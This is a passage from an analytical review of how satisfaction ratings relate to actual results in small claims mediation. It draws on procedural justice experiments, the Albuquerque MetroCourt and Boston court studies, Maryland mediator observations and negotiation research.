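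A year later, van den Bos, Wilke and colleagues (1998) found that the fairness of the procedure still strongly affected how people judged their outcomes when those outcomes were better or worse than they had expected. The effect was weaker when people could compare their outcome with another person's. Expectations are apparently a poor substitute for such a comparison, perhaps because people know that their expectations could be wrong.

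A small claims party usually arrives with an expectation, if only the sum on the claim form. The 1998 experiments suggest that an expectation protects people less from mistaking courtesy for good terms than knowing what someone in a similar position received. However, the other participant in a laboratory is an almost perfect comparison, having done the same task in the same hour. No two disputes over a car repair are that alike, and a party can always find a reason why someone else's settlement doesn't apply.

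The two experiments in *Procedural and Distributive Justice* varied the order in which participants learned whether a procedure was accurate and whether their outcome was favourable. One experiment used written scenarios and the other put people through the procedure. In both, whatever people learned first had more effect on what they judged to be fair. This matters for mediation because parties learn about the process before they learn the outcome.

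*Children Consider Procedures, Outcomes, and Emotions When Judging the Fairness of Inequality* cites several earlier studies in which procedures had little effect on fairness judgements once researchers drew attention to unequal outcomes. It also cites studies in which adults rejected random allocation of scarce medical resources, even though a lottery treats everyone alike. In these cases everyone can see who went without, unlike in a private settlement between two parties.

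### Fair process and bad results in 45 samples

Most early researchers asked whether process mattered on average. Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 samples to learn when it matters, and found that it matters more when the result is bad. The invented ratings below illustrate this with how people might rate a mediation programme out of 10.

| | Bad result | Good result | Gain from a good result |
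|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair process | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Fair process | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Gain from fair process | 4 | 1 | |

A fair process adds four points for people who did badly and one point for people who did well. Similarly, a good result adds four points when the process was unfair and one when it was fair. Both comparisons describe the same interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. People sometimes call this the low-low pattern because the score of 3, for those who had an unfair process and a bad result, is much lower than the other three.

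In the example, a survey is also less informative about results when mediators are courteous. If individual ratings vary equally in all four groups, detecting the one-point gap takes about 16 times as many respondents as detecting the four-point gap, because the number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the gap.

Some of these interactions between process and result may arise because rating scales have a maximum. If the gains from a fair process and a good result simply added up, people with both would give a rating of 11, which a ten-point scale can't record. Behavioural measures can have limits too, since in an experiment on theft the amount stolen can't fall below zero. But such limits are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, given how many different measures show it.

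Brockner and Wiesenfeld drew on studies of events as varied as relocations, smoking bans and drug testing. They also included a survey of 1,100 bank employees, in which views of the pay system's procedures and of its results combined in the usual way to predict commitment to the bank. Most of the samples were American, but four Dutch samples, two from Hong Kong and one from Germany showed the same pattern. The main weakness is that their table gives details only of studies that found a significant interaction on at least one major measure, so readers can't tell from it how often researchers looked for an interaction and found none.

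Some researchers have found a high-high pattern, in which people react especially well when both process and result are good and about equally poorly otherwise. In the example, the ratings might then be 3, 4, 4 and 8. Bianchi, Brockner and Van den Bos later proposed that trust in the authority determines which pattern appears. In their three studies, people who trusted it showed the low-low pattern, and people who distrusted it showed the high-high one. They suggest that people react most when their experience departs from what they expected, as when someone who trusts a court loses unfairly, or someone who distrusts it is treated well and wins.

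A survey about a Swiss town's budget vote, reported in *Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland*, found something similar to the high-high pattern. Winners who thought the process fairer gave the outcome an average legitimacy score of 10.03, against 7.88 for winners who thought it less fair. Among people who thought the process less fair, winners' and losers' scores did not differ significantly. A fair process did not necessarily make up for losing. The survey measured opinions of the process rather than varying the process itself, so some people may have rated the process as fairer because they liked the outcome.

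If Bianchi and colleagues are right, satisfaction surveys should be least informative about results among people who trust the institution most, and more informative among those who distrust it. For people who had a fair process, a good result adds only one point in the low-low example but four in the high-high example.

### Where well-treated losers put the blame

In *High procedural fairness heightens the effect of outcome favorability on self-evaluations*, Brockner, Heuer and colleagues (2002) looked outside the laboratory for the reversed pattern that Brockner and Wiesenfeld had noted in people's self-evaluations. They asked 276 police officers in an American city to recall a recent encounter with another officer, rate its outcome and how fairly the other officer had behaved, and complete a standard self-esteem questionnaire.

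A better outcome went with higher self-esteem when the other officer had behaved fairly, but made no significant difference when the officer had behaved unfairly. Outcome, fairness and their interaction together explained only 3% of the variation in self-esteem. That isn't surprising, since the questionnaire measures how people feel about themselves in general, and one encounter with a colleague is unlikely to change that much.

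Brockner and colleagues explain both patterns by what people blame for the outcome. People who lose through an unfair procedure can blame the procedure, but those who lose through a fair one have less excuse and are more likely to think they deserved it. The institution keeps their support, but they may lose self-respect. Brockner and colleagues cite studies in which people with bad outcomes thought less of themselves when the procedure was fair. A satisfaction survey would measure their goodwill towards the institution but not their loss of self-respect.

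An unfair procedure can therefore be comforting. *Sometimes Unfair Procedures Have Nice Aspects* (van den Bos, Bruins and colleagues, 1999) develops this idea. After a bad outcome, people look for a cause, and they can blame an unfair procedure instead of themselves.

Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) ran an experiment on this question in a legal setting. Participants who experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling than those who experienced an unfair one. But the effect on trust was statistically significant only among participants who put relatively little of the blame for their outcome on outside causes, and it was smaller among those who blamed outside causes more. The researchers measured blame rather than assigning it, so people who differ in how much they blame outside causes may also differ in other ways that affect their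 trust.

In mediation, a claimant who blames a poor settlement on his own weak case will probably rate the mediator well, and he may be right about the case. But if the case was strong and nobody told him so, he blames himself instead of making a complaint about the mediator that he would have been entitled to make.

### When being heard makes things worse

Voice can also backfire. Robert Folger and his colleagues described this frustration effect in the late 1970s, in the same line of experiments that gave the fair process effect its name. In a 1979 experiment, they found that people who had spoken and then received a poor allocation could be more dissatisfied than people who had never had a say. This happened when they learned that a peer also thought the allocation unfair. Like van den Bos's comparisons, the peer's opinion made the result less ambiguous, and the invitation to speak then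 looked more like a pretence.

The experiment suggests that performed listening works on people who have only the mediator's manner to judge by, but can backfire when a friend, a lawyer or another claimant tells them that the terms were bad. The programme has usually surveyed participants before they hear this.

In 2002, Derek Avery and Miguel Quiñones distinguished three things often grouped together as "voice": having the opportunity to speak, speaking, and believing that speaking made a difference. They found that speaking was associated with higher fairness ratings only when people thought it had affected the decision. An experimenter who only compares people with and without an opportunity to speak would miss this. Some people value the opportunity but never use it, so they have said nothing that could be ignored.

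The effect of voice without influence also depends on who is listening. *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* reports two laboratory experiments in which people spoke either before or after a leader's decision. Those who spoke afterwards had more negative emotions and were more willing to withdraw, but only when the leader seemed confident. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people want their voice to have some influence when the leader is confident. The experiments don't demonstrate the frustration effect, which requires late voice to be worse than silence, because they compared late voice with early voice.

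People also notice who else got to speak. In an experiment reported in *How do people react to negative procedures?* (Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and colleagues, 2006), participants reacted worst when the experimenter denied them a say that another participant received, and when both the experimenter and that participant belonged to a different group from theirs. This combination made bias a plausible explanation. A mediator who gives one party much more time than the other risks a similar reaction, particularly if the mediator and the favored party seem to have something in common.

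The most serious exception to the fair process effect concerns morality. The psychologist Linda Skitka argues that people sometimes hold a moral mandate, a conviction that a particular outcome is right or wrong regardless of the process that produces it. In 2000, American federal agents removed Elián González, a six-year-old Cuban boy, from his relatives' home in Miami to return him to his father. Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed Americans before and after the removal. The strength of people's moral convictions about the case predicted how fairly they later thought it had been handled, while their earlier views of the procedure's fairness did not.

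Most small claims don't involve moral convictions, but some do. A tenant who believes her landlord lied to her may care more about an admission than about $300 or a sympathetic hearing. Skitka's work implies that such people are hard to placate with good manners, so a mediator that only pretends to listen is less likely to inflate their ratings. Their ratings are still not a good measure of outcome quality, because a moral conviction can have as little to do with the legal merits as a pleasant mood does.

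### Two judgements that move together

In a 2001 meta-analysis, Neil Hauenstein, Tim McGonigle and Sharon Flinder found an average correlation of .64 between judgements of procedural fairness and outcome fairness. Tyler's Chicago figure of .61 was therefore typical.

A correlation like this is weaker evidence that ratings of process reflect results than people sometimes assume, because both judgements come from the same person. They could agree because fair procedures produce deserved results, because people infer one kind of fairness from the other, or because someone in a good mood rates everything highly. The van den Bos experiments show that people do infer one from the other, especially when they lack information. In that situation, we would expect a high correlation whatever the quality of the terms.

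The correlation of .64 also means that the two judgements share about 41% of their variation, so a regression that includes both estimates their separate effects less precisely. Claims that process matters more than outcome are safest when they come from experiments that vary the two independently, or from studies that measure the outcome in money or another unit that doesn't depend on the participant's opinion.

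### From the laboratory to a real dispute

Critics often object that this research relies on students, imaginary conflicts and tiny rewards. MacCoun replies that artificiality is a reason to check whether a finding holds elsewhere, and that researchers have checked this one in dozens of settings. The large differences between laboratory and field results reported in a meta-analysis of 190 studies turned out to come from a statistical error. Even criminal defendants with long prison sentences are more satisfied when they think the process was fair, so the effect doesn't seem limited to students competing for small rewards.

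*Procedural justice in authority relations* (Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke, 2007) found in two experiments that voice had less influence on people's judgements of a procedure when their outcomes depended strongly on the authority's decision. The proposed explanation is that people in that position assume the authority may not consider their views. Depending on an authority is different from having a lot at stake, so the finding doesn't show that laboratory studies exaggerate the effect of voice on litigants, who have a lot at stake. A party in mediation can refuse any proposal, so if the explanation is right, voice might influence ratings of a mediator more than ratings of a judge, even in the same dispute.

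A clearer limitation is that most of these experiments last about an hour, and participants rate the procedure before they could meet anyone who did better. The experiments are therefore good evidence about the first impression that a survey records at the end of a mediation session, but poor evidence about what the same people would say a year later, when they may have compared outcomes with others or tried to collect the money. Later sessions could also change the effect, since people would have a chance to notice that speaking keeps making no difference.

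In nearly all of these experiments, someone else imposes the result, so feeling heard can change a participant's rating but not the goal, the prize or the ruling. This makes the experiments clean, but it also leaves their largest gap, because a mediated settlement needs the parties' consent. If a considerate mediator makes a claimant readier to accept $200, the process has changed the result as well as the rating, and an experiment with a fixed result cannot detect that. Testing this would require randomly assigning people to mediators who listen with more or less apparent care, letting them bargain over real money, and recording the worst offer they would accept.

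## Courts and mediation programmes that recorded both ratings and results

In court, people bargain over their own money, but researchers lack the control they have in a laboratory. Litigants decide whether to mediate and whether to settle, and a strong case can bring someone both more money and a better opinion of the process. Court studies are therefore more useful for measuring how closely ratings and results are correlated than for explaining why.

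### Who received least in Albuquerque, and who was most satisfied

MetroCourt, a study of small claims in Albuquerque, New Mexico, is probably the best-known example of conflicting ratings and results. The data give some support to both parts of the usual summary, that minority women did badly in mediation and liked it best, but they are less clear-cut than it suggests.

The Metropolitan Court heard civil claims of up to $5,000. Between September 1990 and August 1991, researchers picked newly answered claims at random, and the chief judge wrote to the parties to explain mediation and set a date. Mediation was voluntary. Volunteer mediators worked in pairs, and sessions lasted a median of 70 minutes. The mediators were trained not to give opinions on settlements or on what a court would probably decide. For comparison, the researchers collected cases that judges had decided after a hearing.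 They interviewed the parties by telephone, usually within eight weeks, and reached 88% of mediation parties and 79% of court parties.

LaFree and Rack, in *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes* (1996), compared monetary outcomes in 153 mediated and 306 adjudicated cases. They left out mediations that ended without agreement and results they could not reliably convert into dollars, such as a repair or the return of property.

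Their measure was the monetary outcome ratio. A claimant who asks for $1,000 and settles for $700 has a ratio of .70. Vidmar had proposed first subtracting from both figures whatever the respondent admitted owing, so that the ratio covers only the money in dispute. If the respondent had admitted owing $400, Vidmar's ratio would be (700 − 400) ÷ (1,000 − 400), or .50.

Neither version is clearly better. The simple ratio counts money that the respondent might have paid anyway. Vidmar's ratio can differ between claimants who asked for and received the same amounts. Suppose two claimants each ask for $1,000 and settle for $500, but one respondent had admitted owing $400 and the other $100. The Vidmar ratios are .17 and .44, so the claimant whose respondent admitted less appears to have done much better. This matters in Albuquerque, where respondents admitted less when the claimant belonged to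 a minority. Admissions can also be hard to establish. In a study of courts near Boston, plaintiffs and defendants agreed only 67% of the time on how much the defendant had admitted.

Claimants averaged lower in mediation than in court by both ratios, but the difference was significant only by Vidmar's ratio (.515 in mediation and .611 in court), not by the simple ratio (.614 and .654). LaFree and Rack relied mainly on the simple ratio, because admissions were closely tied to the kind of case and to whether the parties mediated. The table gives their averages for claimants. "Anglo" means non-Hispanic white, and most of the minority claimants were Hispanic.

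| Claimants | Ratio in mediation | Cases | Ratio in court | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority women | .458 | 21 | .653 | 37 |
| Minority men | .398 | 27 | .553 | 70 |
| Anglo women | .689 | 51 | .601 | 67 |
| Anglo men | .712 | 54 | .735 | 132 |

In mediation, minority women settled for an average of 46% of what they had claimed, and Anglo men for 71%. Respondents differed less: Anglo women paid the smallest share, 48.5%, but no group's share differed significantly from that of Anglo men.

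The *MetroCourt Project Final Report* (Hermann, LaFree and colleagues, 1993) covered satisfaction as well as money. Minority claimants were more likely than other claimants to be satisfied with mediation, and minority women were the most satisfied group. Anglo women, who had done well as respondents, were the least satisfied. The satisfaction ranking was not an exact reversal of the monetary ranking, since minority men received the smallest share.

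### What the Albuquerque figures leave open

Part of the gap in money came from the kinds of cases people brought. Businesses suing over unpaid bills usually recovered a large share of their claims, and minority claimants brought fewer such cases and were less likely to have a lawyer. When LaFree and Rack adjusted for nine features of the cases and parties, the shortfall in mediation relative to Anglo men fell from .31 to .15 for minority women and from .38 to .20 for minority men. Only the shortfall for minority men remained statistically significant. After the same adjustment, court outcomes did not differ significantly by ethnicity or gender.

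The adjustment makes the satisfaction of minority women less puzzling, but it does not show that their settlements were good. If an unpaid bill is easier to prove than a dispute between neighbours, 46% may have been a reasonable average for the claims they brought. But a lawyer helps people get what they are owed, so adjusting for whether they had one may hide part of a real disadvantage. The ratio cannot show whether the settlements were good, because it compares them with what the claimants asked for, not with what the claims were worth.

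Some of the evidence suggests that the disparity depended partly on the mediators' ethnicity. When both mediators were Anglo, Anglo claimants averaged .715 and minority claimants .374. When both belonged to minorities, the averages were .607 and .495. The second comparison includes only 16 minority claimants, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from nothing to about .3. That is too uncertain to support the claim, sometimes made, that minority mediators eliminated the disparity.

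In one case, a Hispanic man sued his Anglo neighbours for vandalism. He had witnesses, and the neighbours had already confessed to most of the damage. The two mediators, both Anglo, still described him as "rigid and authoritarian" and began helping the neighbours clarify what they wanted.

The settlement rate would have been misleading too, although the numbers here are tiny. Ten minority women brought claims to mediation sessions where both mediators were women. All ten cases settled, nine during the session and one immediately afterwards, but the average ratio was .06 in the six cases where it was usable. LaFree and Rack suspect that when a respondent refused to pay and the claimant was open to other terms, women mediators were more likely than men to encourage a resolution instead of sending the case back to court.

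Some of those claimants may have received something they wanted more than money. Minority claimants settled for non-monetary terms about twice as often as Anglo claimants (26.1% compared with 12.5%), and they were significantly more satisfied when a settlement included something substantial besides money. A claimant who got her car repaired could therefore raise her group's satisfaction without affecting its average ratio, which did not include her.

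Not all the claimants who reported being satisfied were content. A Hispanic woman who owned a jewellery business sued an Anglo businessman for the cost of a silver belt buckle he had damaged, and accepted a non-monetary settlement. "I was not happy with it," she told the researchers, adding that she had not felt comfortable confronting him. Yet she reported being "very satisfied" with the outcome. She may have cared more about ending the confrontation than about the buckle, or she may have given the interviewer a polite answer, and her score doesn't distinguish between the two.

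A low ratio can also be a deliberate choice. Some of the Anglo women in mediation were lawyers collecting debts, and one said she let debtors tell her what they could afford because "you get more that way". The court did not routinely back mediated agreements with an order, so a claimant had reason to prefer a smaller sum that the other side would pay. The monetary outcome ratio measures the amount promised or ordered, whether or not anyone pays it, so a broken promise of $700 counts for more than a $500 payment.

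Hermann and colleagues found that claimants in general were as satisfied with the process and outcome of mediation as with those of court, and equally satisfied in the longer term. Respondents preferred mediation. A study would have to compare minority women who mediated with minority women who went to court, as well as with Anglo claimants, to show that mediation satisfied them more while giving them worse results.

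The comparison is also between groups, not individuals. Minority women as a group received less and gave higher ratings, but those who settled for 80% of their claims may well have been happier than those who settled for 10%. Both can be true if one group expects less from the legal system or answers interviewers more kindly. To judge a settlement from one party's rating, a person needs to know how ratings relate to results within groups, and differences between group averages do not show that.

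Even the difference in satisfaction is less certain than it looks. *Process Matters* (Howe and Fiala, 2008) analysed survey answers from parties to 281 New Mexico small claims mediations in 1990 and 1991, almost certainly the MetroCourt cases, and found that ethnicity and gender did not affect satisfaction. People were more satisfied when the mediator seemed neutral, kept control of the session and let them state their views. Both findings could be right if the difference between groups was small, or if minority women rated their mediators higher on those points, because an analysis that included those ratings would attribute the difference to the mediators' conduct. Attributing these women's satisfaction to false consciousness would require evidence of what they believed their claims were worth.

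It is also unclear how far the Albuquerque results apply elsewhere. *Minorities, Mediation and Method* (Bernard, 2008), a qualitative study of 125 cases involving minorities, drew on four years of observing mediation in another city's small claims court. It suggested that ethnicity might matter less than gender. In Albuquerque, by contrast, Anglo women did about as well in mediation as Anglo men.

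### How closely individual ratings follow the money

The Boston study, *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court*, allows comparisons between individuals, which the MetroCourt averages do not. Wissler interviewed 281 litigants from four courts, 6 to 12 weeks after their court dates. Of their cases, 72 had settled in mediation, 53 had gone to trial after trying mediation, and 96 had gone to trial without mediation.

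On a five-point scale, people who settled in mediation rated the fairness of the process 4.35 on average, and people who only had a trial rated their trial 3.73. People who went to trial after mediation failed rated the mediation 4.38 and the trial 3.43, which suggests that the difference came from the procedures and not just from the sort of people who mediate. But opinions of the outcome did not differ significantly between those who settled and those who only had a trial.

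Wissler then looked at how each litigant's ratings varied with three measures of how well the case had gone.

| Measure of the result | Correlation with rating of process | Correlation with rating of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the claim awarded or agreed | .13 | .23 |
| Better or worse than the litigant had expected | .46 | .71 |
| Closer to what the litigant or the other side wanted | .53 | .83 |

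The share of the claim accounts for less than 2% of the variation in ratings of the process and about 5% in ratings of the outcome. Vidmar's version of the ratio produced a similar pattern. This is good evidence that ratings are only weakly related to results in the kind of court where a mediation programme might use a satisfaction survey.

The other two rows need more care because they record opinions that people gave in the same interview as their ratings, and someone who says the result was close to what he wanted has nearly said that he is satisfied with it. Still, people's sense of having done better than the other side correlated at .66 with whether the award was more than half the claim. Litigants generally knew who had won, but they did not judge the process mainly by that.

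Winners and losers also differed much less in their ratings of mediation than in their ratings of trial, and mediation's ratings were higher than trial's only among people who had lost. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review would predict this, but people who lost in mediation also tended to lose by less. About 43% of mediated settlements fell between a quarter and three quarters of the claim, compared with 18% of awards in cases that went straight to trial, so the smaller gap in ratings may be partly due to the results themselves.

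In the federal arbitration study by Lind and colleagues described earlier, litigants' fairness ratings predicted acceptance of an award more than twice as strongly as the award's size did. An arbitrator who wanted fewer people to demand trials might therefore achieve more by treating litigants better than by making larger awards. However, these litigants could still have a trial, and an award's size reveals little about its quality unless we know roughly what the case was worth.

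Litigants in New Jersey's arbitration programme chose arbitration, although it was the slower procedure. A court that had introduced arbitration to save time would have to count the longer cases as a failure, despite the programme's popularity.

### When the result is a prison sentence

*Procedural Justice in Felony Cases* (Casper, Tyler and Fisher, 1988) tested whether procedure still matters to people with far more at stake. The study used interviews with men charged with felonies in Baltimore, Detroit and Phoenix, held soon after arrest and again when the case was over. The analysis covers the 411 men who were convicted. About half went to jail or prison, and the median prison term was three years.

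The researchers scored procedural justice using 16 questions about the lawyer, the prosecutor and the judge, such as whether the lawyer had listened and whether the judge had been unbiased. They measured outcome fairness by asking each man whether his sentence was heavier or lighter than most people got for the same crime. They then used both measures and the length of his sentence to predict whether he thought he had been treated fairly overall. The standardised weights were .40 for procedural justice, .21 for the comparison with other sentences and .19 for sentence length. Among the men who went to jail or prison, the weights were almost the same, at .45, .21 and .17.

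Casper and colleagues declined to conclude that procedure mattered more than the sentence. They had asked 16 questions about procedure but only one about how the sentence compared with others, and a longer scale usually predicts better because it contains less random error. Some of the 16 questions also concerned substance. For example, a defendant who says his lawyer fought hard and gave good advice may be describing work that shortened his sentence.

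Sentence length predicted the procedural score better than the other nine variables the researchers tried. Men with harsher sentences tended to think the procedure less fair, with a correlation of .39. Fairness ratings in these cases therefore partly reflected results, and did so noticeably more than ratings of small claims procedures in Boston, perhaps because a prison term is harder to overlook than the difference between $500 and $700.

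Whether a man went to trial or pleaded guilty made no detectable difference to his rating of the procedure's fairness, even though a trial seems to offer a defendant more voice. Most of the trials took place before a judge without a jury and lasted half a day or less. Men who spent more time talking to their lawyer did give higher ratings, a pattern that a researcher would have missed by scoring procedures only on their official opportunities to speak.

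These defendants also knew what the usual result was, which most small claims parties do not. More than a quarter had already served a prison term, and only 12% had never been arrested before. The men who thought their sentences were unusually heavy had, on average, received more time than the researchers' model predicted from their charge, record, time in detention and plea. People with enough experience could apparently judge a result with some accuracy, which is encouraging for the idea of giving small claims parties a reliable comparison before they settle.

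### Programmes where the two kinds of satisfaction agree

Participants' ratings of process and outcome are often correlated, even when one is much higher than the other. *An Evaluation of Selected Mediation Programs in the Massachusetts Trial Court* (Maiman, 1997) found high satisfaction with both. In the Superior Court programmes, 89–94% of participants were satisfied with the fairness of the process and 51–71% with the outcome, according to Resolution Systems Institute, an American organisation that evaluates court mediation. The two ratings were still highly correlated.

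Ratings of process and outcome can be correlated even when the outcome gets a lower average. If everyone rated the outcome one point below the process, the correlation would be perfect. The gap in Massachusetts means that a fair number of people liked the process but not the outcome, although the correlation shows that those who were happiest with one tended to be happiest with the other. In Boston, too, the two ratings correlated at .61, but neither was closely related to the share of the claim that people received.

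The wording of a question can affect ratings as much as its subject. Resolution Systems Institute's *General Civil*, which summarises Wissler's review of mediation in larger civil cases, reports that 72% of parties thought the process was fair but only about half were satisfied with it. A programme could truthfully advertise the fairness figure and omit the satisfaction figure.

Mediation shows modest benefits when results are averaged across many programmes. Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes*, a meta-analysis, found average effects in mediation's favour of .14 for perceived fairness, .13 for satisfaction with the process and .10 for satisfaction with the outcome, where zero would mean no difference. The effect on compliance was .16, but it came from five studies and reflected compliance as participants perceived it. All four effects could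 be measured without examining the terms of a settlement.

### Who keeps to the agreement

Courts hope that people who feel fairly treated will do what they agreed to do. In Wissler's study, defendants' ratings of the process and the outcome had no significant relationship with how much they paid. But defendants paid a larger proportion when they owed less (a correlation of −.39) and when the sum was a smaller share of the claim (−.36). A claimant who accepts a smaller settlement may therefore be more likely to collect it.

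It is not settled whether defendants who think the outcome fair are more likely to comply. McEwen and Maiman found in Maine that they were. In the Boston courts, about 62% of defendants complied fully after mediation and 60% after trial without mediation, a much smaller difference than in Maine. In Tyler and Huo's Californian survey, trust and fair treatment were poor predictors of compliance with the law. This is a further reason for caution, although obeying the law in general is different from paying a small claims settlement.

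One of the four Boston courts required some litigants to try mediation, and Wissler found that this requirement made no significant difference to settlement, satisfaction or compliance. *Mediating in Courts* (Flynn and Kirgis, 2025) examines settlement and compliance in a Montana court that handles debts, evictions and small claims, at a time when more such courts are making mediation mandatory. The study used public court records from 2019 to 2023. Such records can cover every case, including those of people who would never return a survey, but they contain no ratings to compare with the results.

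### What Maryland's mediators did, and what happened afterwards

Most of these studies relied on participants' descriptions of how a mediator behaved, but *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), from Maryland's Administrative Office of the Courts, used observers. They attended 116 mediations and settlement conferences and sorted the mediators' remarks into 16 categories. The researchers also surveyed participants just before and after the session, telephoned them an average of four months later, and checked the court records after a year.

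The researchers combined the categories into three broader strategies: asking the parties for solutions and summarising their ideas, reflecting back the emotions and interests people had expressed, and offering the mediator's own opinions and solutions. They also measured how much of the session the mediator spent in caucuses, which are private meetings with one side, and asked how many cases the mediator had handled in the past year.

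| Mediator | Straight after the session | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the parties for solutions | More agreements; parties felt less pressured and more understood by each other | Fewer returns to court for enforcement |
| Reflected emotions and interests | Parties more inclined to think that the court cared | No significant effect |
| Spent more time in caucus | Parties less satisfied and more pressured | More returns to court for enforcement |
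| Offered opinions and solutions | No significant effect | Parties less satisfied with the outcome |
| Had handled more cases | Parties felt less understood by each other | Fewer returns to court for enforcement |

Ratings were consistent with results for two of these practices. Asking the parties for solutions was associated with better opinions and fewer enforcement actions, while time in caucus was associated with worse opinions and more enforcement actions. A programme that used its survey to encourage mediators to ask for solutions and spend less time in caucus would probably have done some good.

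Participants felt slightly less understood by each other after working with busier, more experienced mediators, but their cases were less likely to return to court. A programme that chose its mediators by that survey question would have favoured the less experienced ones. The difference in ratings was small, and courts did not assign mediators to cases at random, so the finding is a reason for caution about relying on surveys but does not measure how much harm they would do.

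Reflecting participants' emotions and interests was associated with better attitudes on the day but had no detectable effect later. One would expect the same pattern from performed listening, but this evidence is too weak to conclude that the mediators were only performing. A mediator who repeats someone's concerns may be listening closely, and the researchers reached only 114 of the original 269 participants for the later analysis, too few to rule out a moderate lasting benefit.

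Nothing the observers recorded predicted whether participants felt that the mediator had listened to them, understood them and respected them. One reason may be that nearly everyone gave high ratings. The averages were 4.27 out of 5 for listening without judgement and 4.33 for respect, which left little room for good mediators to stand out. For a smaller study, *Disputant Perceptions of and Satisfaction with a Community Mediation Program*, Alberts, Heisterkamp and McPhee (2005) videotaped 40 sessions and surveyed 108 people. They did find that how much mediators facilitated the discussion affected all of the participants' perceptions, and that resolving the conflict affected their satisfaction.

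Some of the Maryland findings may be due to chance. The regressions on participants' immediate opinions and changes in attitude contain 209 coefficients, of which the researchers marked 25 as statistically significant. If nothing had any effect, about ten would still have passed the usual significance test. Return to court is also an incomplete measure of results. It shows that someone went back to enforce an agreement, but a claimant who gave up on collecting looks the same in the records as one who was paid in full.

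The finding on opinions and solutions bears most directly on what a mediator should tell people. In the later analysis, the strategy of offering opinions and solutions included giving legal information and predicting what a court might do. Participants whose mediators used more of this strategy were less satisfied with the outcome months later and less likely to recommend the process. The researchers could not separate the effect of legal information from that of a mediator pushing a favourite solution. They also did not compare the sums that people agreed to, so claimants who learned how strong their cases were might have obtained better terms despite being less satisfied with them.

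The Administrative Office of the Courts suggested that Maryland discourage mediators from relying heavily on their own opinions and solutions. This fits the programme's aim that parties find their own answers. But the evidence against the practice came from participants' own reports, and a mediator who followed the advice strictly would not have mentioned the treble damages.

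## Negotiators, doctors and teachers judged by satisfaction

Courts rarely know what a claim was worth, so it is hard to check litigants' ratings against their results. Researchers who study negotiation, medicine and teaching have firmer measures of results, such as points, deaths and exam marks. Most of them have asked whether higher ratings go with better results. Far fewer have asked whether rewarding people for ratings makes them change how they work in ways that harm the people they serve, and a weak correlation between ratings and results doesn't show whether it does.

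### How negotiators feel about the points they won

*What do people value when they negotiate?* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, 2006) presents the Subjective Value Inventory, a 16-question survey of how people feel after a negotiation. The researchers first asked 103 students, members of the public and professional negotiators what they had cared about in their own negotiations. Half of them did not mention tangible terms such as the price. Negotiation scholars then sorted the kinds of answer into groups, which became the survey's four parts.

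To test the survey, 104 master's students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology negotiated in pairs over the transfer of recycling equipment between two fictional firms. Each student earned points based on the terms agreed. On some issues one side's gain was the other's loss, while on others the two sides could trade concessions or wanted the same thing. The researchers compared each student's points with those of other students who had played the same role.

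| Part of the survey | Typical question | Correlation with points |
|---|---|---|
| Result | How satisfied are you with your own outcome? | .25 |
| Self | Did you lose face? | −.06 |
| Process | Did your counterpart listen to your concerns? | .16 |
| Relationship | Did the negotiation make you trust your counterpart? | .05 |
| All 16 questions | | .12 |

Only the correlation of .25 was statistically significant, and it means that points accounted for about 6% of the variation in how students felt about their results. The correlations for result and process are very close to those Wissler found in the Boston courts. The classroom exercise had exact scores, yet the link between results and satisfaction was no stronger, which suggests that a poor measure of results was not the reason for the weak link in Boston.

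The students were consistent about how satisfied they were. Their feelings about the result correlated at .83 with their answers to a separate question about satisfaction with the settlement. But they had little idea how well they had done, because a student could add up her own points without knowing what others in her role had obtained or how much more her counterpart would have conceded. Curhan and colleagues point out that people outside a classroom hardly ever find this out either.

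They also cite experiments in which negotiators who concentrated on their aspirations got better deals but were less satisfied with them. This is more worrying than a low correlation, because a single change moved results and satisfaction in opposite directions. A mediator who tells a claimant about treble damages raises the claimant's aspirations in much the same way.

The inventory needs to be adapted for assessing mediators, because its questions about listening and trust are about the other negotiator. A claimant might think that the mediator listened carefully but that the health club did not listen at all.

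### When good feelings lead to later gains

The best argument for taking satisfaction ratings seriously is that they predict what people do next. Weeks after the recycling exercise, the students rated their previous counterparts as possible teammates for another negotiation. The instructor used these ratings to form the teams, and the results of that negotiation counted towards students' grades. In a model predicting the ratings students gave, their overall scores on the inventory had a standardised weight of .42, while the points they had won had a weight of only .05. The model explained only 15% of the variation in teammate ratings.

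Feeling good about one negotiation can also help people earn more in the next. Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, had people negotiate twice. Those who felt better after the first round did better in the second, both individually and jointly, even after the researchers controlled for first-round economic results. People who trust each other may share more information, which helps them find terms that suit both. However, the good feelings were not randomly assigned, so a trait such as sociability might explain both the good feelings and the later results.

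*Getting Off on the Right Foot* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff, 2009) followed people who had negotiated job offers. A year later, those who had felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and their jobs and less inclined to leave, while the economic terms of their offers had no detectable effect on these attitudes. This is weaker evidence than the two-round experiment, since a generally contented person would probably give favourable answers both times. Someone who accepted $5,000 a year less than she could have had also loses that money even if she is satisfied.

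Elfenbein and Curhan, in *The Effects of Subjective Value on Future Consequences*, reject the conventional view that the terms of a deal are the only measure of success and that feelings about it soon pass. Their argument is persuasive when people will meet again, as neighbours, colleagues, or a landlord and tenant do. It applies less to the health club claimant, who was trying to end his relationship with the club. The benefits of feeling good about a deal also seem to come from trust between the negotiators, which a mediator cannot create just by being pleasant to each of them.

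### Satisfied patients who died sooner

The best-known warning about satisfaction comes from a medical study, *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), which used a national survey that followed American adults for two years. The 51,946 respondents reported how often their doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their health care from 0 to 10. The questions about doctors are close to the ones mediation programmes ask.

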